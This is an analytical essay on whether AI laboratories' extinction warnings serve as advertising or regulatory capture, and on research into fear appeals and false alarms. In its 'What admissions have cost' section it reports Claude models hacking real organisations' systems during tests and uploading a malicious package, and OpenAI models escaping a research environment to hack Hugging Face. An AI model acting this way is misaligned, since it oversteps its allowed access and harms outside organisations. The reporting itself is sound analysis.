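Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 to complain about critics who take a company's boasts at face value and turn them into fears. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* relays an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, and a critic who warns that Meta has built a "mind-control ray" is repeating that sales pitch.

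Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix apply a similar idea to the companies themselves in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, published in November 2026. They compare alarm about AI with a moral panic, in which the press and politicians exaggerate the threat from some group, usually a marginalised one. They argue that the panic about AI is unusual because it is spread mainly by the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading laboratories. Announcing that a product could destroy civilisation, they write, "implicitly certifies its immense power", and therefore its market value. They also argue that talk of future catastrophe pushes aside disputes over energy, water, labour and the ownership of data, and that licensing and costly compliance rules could favour the established laboratories, depending on how legislators design them.

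David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the last of these charges against Anthropic. On 14 October 2025 he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture is when an industry or firm shapes rules for its own advantage. He said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks had an interest in the matter too, since venture capitalists invest in startups.

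### Warnings from people with no AI to sell

If the warnings were only advertising, few people who gain nothing from higher sales would give them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most respected researchers in the field. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers.

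The signatures show that concern extended well beyond the companies, but not how worried the signatories were. Bruce Schneier, who later called Anthropic's Project Glasswing a public relations move, also signed. Within days he explained that he did not expect AI to cause human extinction, and had meant that its risks should be taken as seriously as those of pandemics and nuclear war.

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is more informative because it asked for probabilities. Between September and November 2025, its 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. After each round they read one another's anonymous reasons and could change their answers. They came from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have had a commercial interest in AI. The experts judged these five risks the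 most severe if companies and governments carried on as before:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

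Two of the five, reckless competition and the concentration of power, are largely complaints about AI companies. A campaign to promote the industry probably wouldn't include them.

However, the study does not support the most frightening estimates. It counted as a catastrophe any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, which is far short of extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The Delphi researchers cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists tend to rate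 extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. Specialists who have no shares to promote still have a career interest in the subject being important.

If alarm were good advertising, we would also expect most AI developers to use it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend. Hardly any of the 200 companies acknowledged the risk of dangerous capabilities. The sample left out several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange, so it does not describe the firms that Luccioni and LaCroix had most in mind. But the results do count against the claim that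 the industry as a whole cultivates alarm, at least in public documents.

### What Anthropic told its investors

American law makes a company liable to investors if its prospectus misstates or omits something important, so a company that exaggerates in speeches ought to be more careful there. Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026 as the company prepared to sell shares, repeated its warning, telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*) and run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

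The length of the prospectus's list of risks proves little, because liability for omissions encourages lawyers to list everything. Anthropic would also have found it hard to leave extinction out. Its chief executive had published his estimate, and one of its safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The warning in the prospectus may therefore have followed from the public warnings, in which case it does not independently confirm them. None of the passages that Nolan quotes gives a probability, and human extinction appears in the same list as the possible loss of key staff.

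Anthropic's statements about its own weaknesses are more revealing, because they give investors reasons to pay less for its shares. It wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, and the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), published a month before the filing became public, adds that Anthropic was unsure what return its safety spending would bring.

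The prospectus is still a sales document. In a letter to shareholders, the founders presented Anthropic as created largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, which makes the dangers a reason to invest. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic does not warn the public about AI while reassuring investors, but it does not show that the warnings hurt its business.

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Amodei replied that the industry had lost the public's trust mainly because it had not yet delivered the benefits it promised. Baker's complaint and the theory that warnings serve as advertising can both be partly right, since a warning may impress corporate customers while alarming people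 who live near a planned data centre.

### Do catastrophes crowd out present harms?

Luccioni and LaCroix do not measure whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about AI's current harms, and some of their own evidence suggests the warnings do not. They describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 American midterm elections, and list cities, states and a country that had temporarily halted construction. People objected to the strain on electricity, water and land. This opposition grew while people were warning of extinction, although it might have grown faster without those warnings.

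The Delphi experts did not treat the two kinds of danger as competing concerns either. Assuming that companies and governments would take practical, affordable precautions, they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). In an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about present harms.

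Vinsel's complaint may apply more fairly to researchers than to the public. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he criticised scholars who deplore technology's harms but choose to study the latest much-hyped invention, which hardly anyone uses yet. Scholars and legislatures both have limited time, so time spent on one subject leaves less for others.

A firm can also use present harms to distract from future ones, and at least one developer has tried to turn legislators' attention that way. In a letter about a Californian safety bill, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI, and suggested that states could instead work on hiring bias and deepfakes. Rules on hiring bias mainly bind employers, and rules on deepfakes mainly bind the people who make them, whereas rules on catastrophic risk bind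 companies like OpenAI.

### Who fought the rules

Sacks's charge implies that the companies warning of catastrophe will support binding rules, and that these rules will burden small competitors more than the companies themselves. OpenAI's behaviour fitted the first part in May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI models. A rich company could meet a licensing requirement more easily than a new one.

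OpenAI took a different position once legislators wrote a binding bill. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California debated in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols. In the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Wiener describes it as a liability law. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would weaken America's lead. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision" of it. Google and Meta also objected, as did the venture capital industry in NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024).

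Anthropic viewed SB 1047 more favourably, but did not champion it. It first wrote that it did not support the bill in its existing form and proposed substantial changes. After legislators adopted many of them, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

A year later Wiener returned with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill and, according to The Decoder, was the only major AI company to back it openly. GovTech names Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents, though both spoke well of the law after Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. That year OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership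 with the federal government, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both proposals.

The record therefore contradicts Sacks for most of the industry. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, but OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047. Of the three companies, his charge could fit only Anthropic. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic, whose own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, would not have asked the state to exempt startups if it had wanted to crush them.

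The exemption does less for medium-sized competitors. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, but only 0.07% for Anthropic. Anthropic also gave up little by endorsing SB 53. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic was earning about every 75 minutes. Support for such a light law is weak evidence that a company is sincere. But capture in Sacks's sense requires driving companies out of the market, and the law is too light to do that.

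A broader version of the charge is better supported. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) defines capture as undue influence by an industry over the people who regulate it. That could include weakening or blocking a law as well as shaping one to suit the firm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, notes that capture need not involve corruption and that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones. Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 and the campaigns against both bills show that developers had a great deal of influence, though people will disagree about how much of it was undue. Developers can have this kind of influence without frightening the public, and OpenAI and Meta used theirs to argue for less regulation.

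Sacks repeated his accusation in August 2026. In a post defending Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks then warned that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn, who reported the exchange, accepted that large firms usually find it easier to comply with regulation, but pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The better test of Anthropic will be how it responds to a law that hurts its own business, such as a licensing system that delays its releases.

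### What admissions have cost

A company risks little by making a prediction if nobody can hold it to account. According to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within a year, perhaps in as little as six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the internet. The deadline makes this warning easier to check than most. But if no such takeover has happened by September 2027, he could still say that AI had been capable of it and nobody had tried.

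Admitting to past incidents carries more risk. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

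The report suggests that Claude is good at hacking, which may impress some customers, but they also learn from it that Anthropic could not set up a safe test and that its models continued despite signs that they were doing real damage. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

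The admissions may not have caused the inquiry, which began in the summer and also covers OpenAI. The organisations that the models broke into might also have gone public if Anthropic had kept quiet. Still, a company's detailed account of its own failures helps investigators, as any lawyer would have told Anthropic. The September report is therefore better evidence of candour than warnings about extinction are.

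OpenAI's response to a similar incident was both costly and promotional. In July 2026, its models escaped from a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. When it described these measures, OpenAI also revealed that an unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's safety rules. This warning also let customers and competitors know that a very capable model was coming.

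Anthropic has more clearly lost business because of the limits it puts on its customers. It refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court when it filed its prospectus. The refusal shows that the company will sometimes give up business on principle, although this principle had little to do with extinction.

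### Why laboratories might warn too little

Critics who call a warning an advertisement usually think it is aimed at customers and investors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers what competitors learn from warnings. He begins with Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, which Altman called fear-based marketing, and observes that OpenAI learned from it that such a model was possible. He then uses a mathematical model to explore what happens if laboratories know, before they make an announcement, that rivals will learn from it.

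In Ding's model, a laboratory tests its AI and sometimes finds evidence of a danger that others can verify. Such findings are more common in laboratories that have made an important advance. The laboratory can stay silent or publish a warning, which costs money to prepare but lets other people protect themselves. A rival sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. The confirmed danger gives the rival a reason to be careful, because an accident would hurt both firms. But the warning is also evidence that the laboratory is ahead, which gives the rival a reason to hurry. A laboratory with a valuable lead has the most to lose if the rival does so.

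The main result is that the most advanced laboratories keep quiet more often than the others, even though every warning in the model is true. In Ding's numerical example, advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings and less advanced ones report 28%. Both would report 33% if the rival could not see the warnings. The rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If it always sped up, too few advanced laboratories would issue warnings for a warning to remain a sign of progress worth chasing.

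In Ding's model, if preventing an accident is a laboratory's only reward for speaking, its warnings always make an accident less likely, even after the rival reacts. The laboratory would have no reason to give a warning that did more harm than good. Publicity or a subsidy can change this. A moderate reward leads laboratories to give useful warnings they would otherwise withhold. In Ding's example, however, a large reward makes the rival speed up after every warning, and the warnings then raise the risk of an accident. This gives some support to the critics' worry about publicity, even if no laboratory exaggerates.

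When laboratories in the example can also report privately to defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the warnings reduce accident risk more than six times as much as they would without the private channel. SB 53 creates a limited version of this channel by requiring developers to give the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Anthropic had argued for the law on similar grounds, writing that without it laboratories might cut back their disclosures to compete.

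The percentages come from numbers that Ding chose, so they don't measure how often real laboratories stay silent. He also assumes that a warning reveals only the danger, whereas Anthropic published Mythos's test results along with its warning. Nobody can tell from public records whether that announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI has reacted to news of progress elsewhere. The company says it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. Ding's model also includes only true warnings, so it cannot help anyone recognise an exaggerated one.

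The charge that the warnings are advertising is true only in a weaker form than the companies' critics give it. Warnings of catastrophe do make a company's models sound powerful, and Anthropic's founders have used the danger to help sell shares. But advertising cannot explain why so many people with no AI to sell are worried, or why a company would publish the failures of its own models. There is little evidence that the warnings distract the public from present harms. Sacks's version of the capture charge is wrong about OpenAI and Google, which fought the rules he said such companies wanted, and he has not shown that it is true of Anthropic. The companies' influence over the laws that govern them is much better documented, and they have used it mostly to keep those laws weak.

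## What frightening messages and false alarms do to an audience

People who warn of a danger usually hope fear will move their audience to act. Researchers call such messages fear appeals and have tested them in hundreds of experiments since the 1950s, mostly on health and road safety and much less often on computer security or AI. On average, fear appeals push people towards the recommended action, but not very far, and the effect depends on whether people believe the action will work. Researchers have also studied how people respond to false alarms, mainly in weather forecasting, and whether they make sensible allowances for an adviser's financial interest.

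### Controlling the danger or the fear

The most widely accepted theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) explains it with road safety. A driver who watches a film of a crash first judges how severe a crash would be and how likely he is to have one. If the threat seems trivial, he forgets the film. If it seems serious, he becomes afraid and judges whether the recommended action works, such as whether driving slowly prevents crashes (response efficacy), and whether he is able to do it (self-efficacy).

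A driver with high efficacy slows down to control the danger, but one with low efficacy sees no way to reduce it and instead reduces his fear by avoiding the subject or denying that the risk applies to him.

The same news about AI could have opposite effects, depending on whether it comes with advice the reader can follow. Suppose the manager of a small firm reads that criminals are using AI to break into businesses. If the article recommends multi-factor authentication and she knows how to switch it on, she will probably do it. If it says only that attackers now move faster than people can respond, she may decide that nothing she does will matter and stop reading such articles.

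When a warning fails, anyone can use Witte's model to explain the failure afterwards by saying that the audience's efficacy was too low. Some findings do not fit the model well. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) cites a study of smokers in four countries in which those who reacted most strongly against the warnings on cigarette packets were slightly more likely to try to quit. According to the model, people who resist a message should be less likely to follow it.

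### How well fear works

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest review of the experiments. It combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved people in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). A typical person who received a frightening message was therefore more inclined to follow the advice than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

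Messages that included a statement about efficacy had twice the effect of those without one (0.43 compared with 0.21). Messages recommending something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, also had twice the effect of those recommending a habit, such as exercise. If the same is true of computer security, fear is better suited to selling a product, which takes one decision, than to getting people to install updates every month. But these comparisons are between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

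Tannenbaum and colleagues found that the most frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison (a difference of −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24). A vendor that turns a serious threat into an apocalyptic one may therefore persuade no more people. It may still gain readers. People in an experiment have to look at the message, so the experiments do not measure which of dozens of headlines an executive would open.

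In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and two colleagues concluded that the research does not support positive effects of fear appeals. They argued that a threat has no effect, or backfires, unless people believe both that the remedy works and that they can carry it out. Peters, Ruiter and Kok had published a much smaller review in 2013 that looked only at behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, report that review's result as an effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons, too small to distinguish from zero.

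Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, and even messages without an efficacy statement had a positive effect. This is evidence against the claim that fear without efficacy generally does harm, but weaker evidence against the claim that fear fails with people who feel helpless. A message without an efficacy statement can still reach people who already know what to do, as most smokers know that quitting would help. By the end of 2018 the two sides agreed that threats do little for people with low efficacy, and disagreed mainly about whether they make matters worse.

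Bigsby and Albarracín then separated the two kinds of efficacy, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals worked better when they told people the remedy was effective. Telling people they were able to use it made no difference, which neither Witte's model nor Kok and his colleagues would have predicted.

Claims of efficacy strengthen fear appeals, but they may not make commercial warnings more honest. When a vendor says its product stops AI attacks, it is making the claim that buyers are least able to check. The message could persuade them just as well if the product did nothing.

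Efficacy statements do not always help. Moussaoui and colleagues gave 230 people in Mexico and Chile one of three versions of a Red Cross course on preventing heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses. One version described only the dangers, and the other two added practical advice either before or after them. They found no significant difference between the groups in people's intention to change their habits. But they had planned the experiment to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation. To detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, like the one between 0.43 and 0.21, they would have needed about 325 people in each group instead of about 77.

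### Afraid, but driving the same way

A message can frighten people without changing what they do. Carey and colleagues combined 13 experiments on road safety, with 3,044 participants. The messages made people much more afraid (a correlation of 0.64) but had no significant effect on their driving (0.03), which researchers measured by asking about intentions or using simulators and video tests. The comparison is partly indirect, because only four of the experiments measured fear and only two of those also measured driving. Still, a campaign that judges its success by how many viewers it frightens could have no effect on how they drive.

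People who design warnings may not realize that a more frightening message can make readers see a risk as smaller. *Reactions to threatening health messages*, a study that Kok and Peters helped to write, asked people to predict how readers had reacted to health booklets in earlier experiments. The participants correctly expected the more threatening booklets to cause more anxiety. But they also expected readers to like those booklets better and see the risk as greater, when readers had liked them less and seen the risk as smaller. A marketing department that tests a frightening advertisement on its own staff could easily make the same mistake.

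The effect of fear also varies with the audience. Limbu and Huhmann (2024), in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, reviewed 54 experiments on vaccination messages. Of the 38 that measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, 18 found that fear significantly increased the intention, and four others found a negligible or negative effect. Fear worked in 87.5% of the Chinese studies but in only a third of the American ones. Counting successes ignores the size of each effect, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one. But with a gap this large, it is risky to assume that a warning tested in one country will work in another.

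None of the 54 studies followed people over time, so a person who said she would get vaccinated would count as persuaded even if she forgot about it a few days later.

### Warnings about computer security

Security researchers have found some of the same effects. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,500 people saw either one of several versions of a security warning or no fear appeal. A prominent, threatening warning produced more fear and a stronger intention to take precautions than a mild, inconspicuous one. The differences were small, and the groups did not differ significantly in how vulnerable people felt.

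The cyber-doom stories of the previous decade, by contrast, described an overwhelming attack and gave the public little to do about it. In 2013 the National Geographic Channel broadcast *American Blackout*, a film in which a cyberattack cuts off power across the United States for ten days. Sean Lawson, who had argued from history that societies do not collapse in such disasters, later worked with several colleagues to analyse the film and viewers' tweets about it using Witte's model. They concluded that such scenarios were more likely to make people fatalistic than to make them act.

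That conclusion fits the model, but tweets are weak evidence for it. People who post about a film while watching it are not typical of the audience, and many are trying to be funny. A viewer who bought batteries and bottled water without tweeting about it would not appear in the data. The study also had no comparison group that watched a version with practical advice, so it could not show that a lack of efficacy caused the fatalism.

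In 2019 Karen Renaud and Marc Dupuis reviewed research on fear appeals to determine how security researchers should test them. They found that experts disagreed about whether fear helps, and that experiments differed so much in design that it was hard to draw practical advice from them. They proposed a standard procedure for future experiments. Few of the security studies had followed people over time, which matters because spotting fraudulent emails requires attention every day for years, unlike choosing a strong password once.

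Six years later, *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025) again found too little research that followed people over time. It covered 97 publications on how to explain security to users, selected from more than 3,400 records. It also describes a conflict familiar from Witte's work, in which users need to be aware of risks but do not cope well with anxiety. In one study it discusses, people who thought the consequences of phishing were severe behaved no more safely than others. The researchers who ran that study recommended helping people understand how the fraud works instead of only warning them about it.

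### Headlines about extinction

Critics of the AI companies often argue that stories about catastrophe distract the public from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about present problems such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

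The headlines about extinction increased concern about extinction. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

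One result supported the critics, but it was probably due to chance. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many comparisons they had made. When they repeated the test with 4,800 new participants, they found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance too.

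The experiments show that a few headlines do not push present harms out of a reader's mind within minutes. The critics usually ask a broader question. A survey of individual readers cannot detect, for example, whether a legislature holds fewer hearings on discrimination because it is busy with extinction risk.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning may have a larger effect. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed his argument with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections, and answered questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what attendees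 thought before and afterwards.

The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median rose from 50% to 70%. The size of this rise comes mostly from the way the survey recorded answers. Attendees chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are ranked. If 44 people had chosen 60% or more before the event and 45 afterwards, a single changed answer would have moved the median by 20 points.

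The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The experts' initial estimates were similar to everyone else's, so they had room to move in either direction, but they had presumably heard the arguments before.

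The audience was also unusual. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are probably already worried, and 93% of the matched group agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. About half of the audience did not complete both surveys. Those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to show whether the change lasted. Soares also had an interest in the result, as the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits.

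The survey asked about the threat but not about efficacy. Of two people who left the hall thinking that AI would probably end humanity, one might have written to a legislator, and the other might have concluded that nothing could be done and tried not to think about it. In Witte's model these are opposite reactions, but both people would have given the same survey answers.

### Who gives the warning

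Neither AI study can show whether people respond differently to a company's warning than to an academic's. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all their headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the subject would vary. The Harvard audience heard only one speaker. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected a warning from a respected public institution to be more persuasive than a warning from a company that would profit. They could not test this, because most of the experiments they collected gave too little information about the source.

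Their data do include three studies that compared sources with high and low credibility. The most useful is a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Fukada, which also varied efficacy. These were the effects of the frightening message, in standard deviations:

| | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Low efficacy | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| High efficacy | 0.31 | 0.89 |

The source's credibility appears to have mattered at least as much as the remedy's efficacy. Fear worked best when a credible source gave the warning and offered a good remedy, and it did nothing useful when both were missing. But each figure comes from only 76 women and has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.45, so the negative figure could easily be zero.

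The other two studies disagree. One found a slightly larger effect for the more credible source (0.25, compared with 0.06 for the less credible one). The other found a smaller effect for the more credible source (0.25 compared with 0.41), but had only 30 people in each group. A source can also lack credibility for reasons other than money. An AI developer may know more about its models than anyone else and still have a reason to exaggerate, so experiments that compare an expert with an amateur are weak evidence of how people respond to a developer's warnings.

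### When the alarm proves false

The false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, is people's tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones prove wrong. Some of the strongest evidence for it comes from Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's study of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, which compared casualties with the share of earlier warnings in the area that had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The likeliest explanation is that people who had experienced false alarms were slower to take shelter. But casualty records do not show how people responded to the warnings, and places with more false alarms may differ in ways the study did not measure.

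In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide night after night whether to treat a town's roads with salt. Treatment cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. A computer program advised the participants, and the researchers varied how often it gave false alarms, recommending salt on nights that didn't freeze. Participants made worse decisions when the program gave very many false alarms and also when it gave very few, since a program that rarely gives false alarms will miss more freezing nights. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

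Other evidence suggests that the public is more forgiving of false alarms. In a study published in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the share was lower. Neither their estimates nor their reported likelihood of taking shelter was related to the actual false alarm rate in their county. People who haven't noticed how often warnings fail can't lose trust because of it. However, the survey relied on what people said they did, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries.

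These findings are difficult to apply to AI. A tornado either arrives within the hour or does not, so everyone can see whether the warning was right. A prediction that AI will "eventually" cause a disaster can never be shown to be a false alarm, so a company that makes one may keep its credibility longer than a forecaster who is usually right. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, some critics brought up OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 seven years earlier. That looks like a false-alarm effect that carried over from one company to another, but nobody has measured how many people took Mythos less seriously because of GPT-2.

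### How much trust one mistake should cost

Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much. Suppose a listener hears a warning and thinks it equally likely to come from the careful source in the opening example, which warned in 90% of real cases and 10% of unreal ones, or from the seller, which warned in 95% and 70%. The listener should therefore expect a warning in 92.5% of real cases and 40% of unreal ones, which are the averages of the two. If 10% of threats are real, the chance that this one is real after the warning is

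(0.10 × 0.925) ÷ (0.10 × 0.925 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 20%.

Now suppose the threat turns out to be unreal. The seller gives false alarms seven times as often as the careful source, so the odds that the listener is dealing with the seller rise from even to seven to one. The next time this source gives a warning, the listener should expect such a warning in about 94% of real cases and 62.5% of unreal ones. The chance that the new threat is real is then

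(0.10 × 0.944) ÷ (0.10 × 0.944 + 0.90 × 0.625) = 14%.

After one false alarm, a warning from this source adds less than half as much to the original 10% as it did before. But the listener would be wrong to ignore the source, since 14% is still higher than 10%. The result also depends on how much the listener doubted the source at the start. A listener who began certain that the source was careful would give a second warning a 50% chance of being right, the same as the first, because even careful sources are sometimes wrong.

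A correct warning does little to restore trust, because the seller also warns about nearly all real threats. It even moves the odds very slightly towards the seller. Trust recovers when the source has the chance to raise a false alarm and does not, though hardly anyone keeps a record of these silences. The careful source stays silent about 90% of unreal threats and the seller about only 30%, so each such silence triples the odds that the source is careful. After two of them, the odds would be nine to seven in favour of the careful source, and the next warning would raise the probability of a threat from 10% to 22%.

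### Disclosing an interest

Requiring sellers to disclose that they are sellers is an obvious remedy for the listener's uncertainty. In the example, a listener who learned this before the first warning would put the threat at 13% instead of 20%. Disclosure works only if the listener discounts the warning by the right amount and the seller behaves as before. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, neither condition held.

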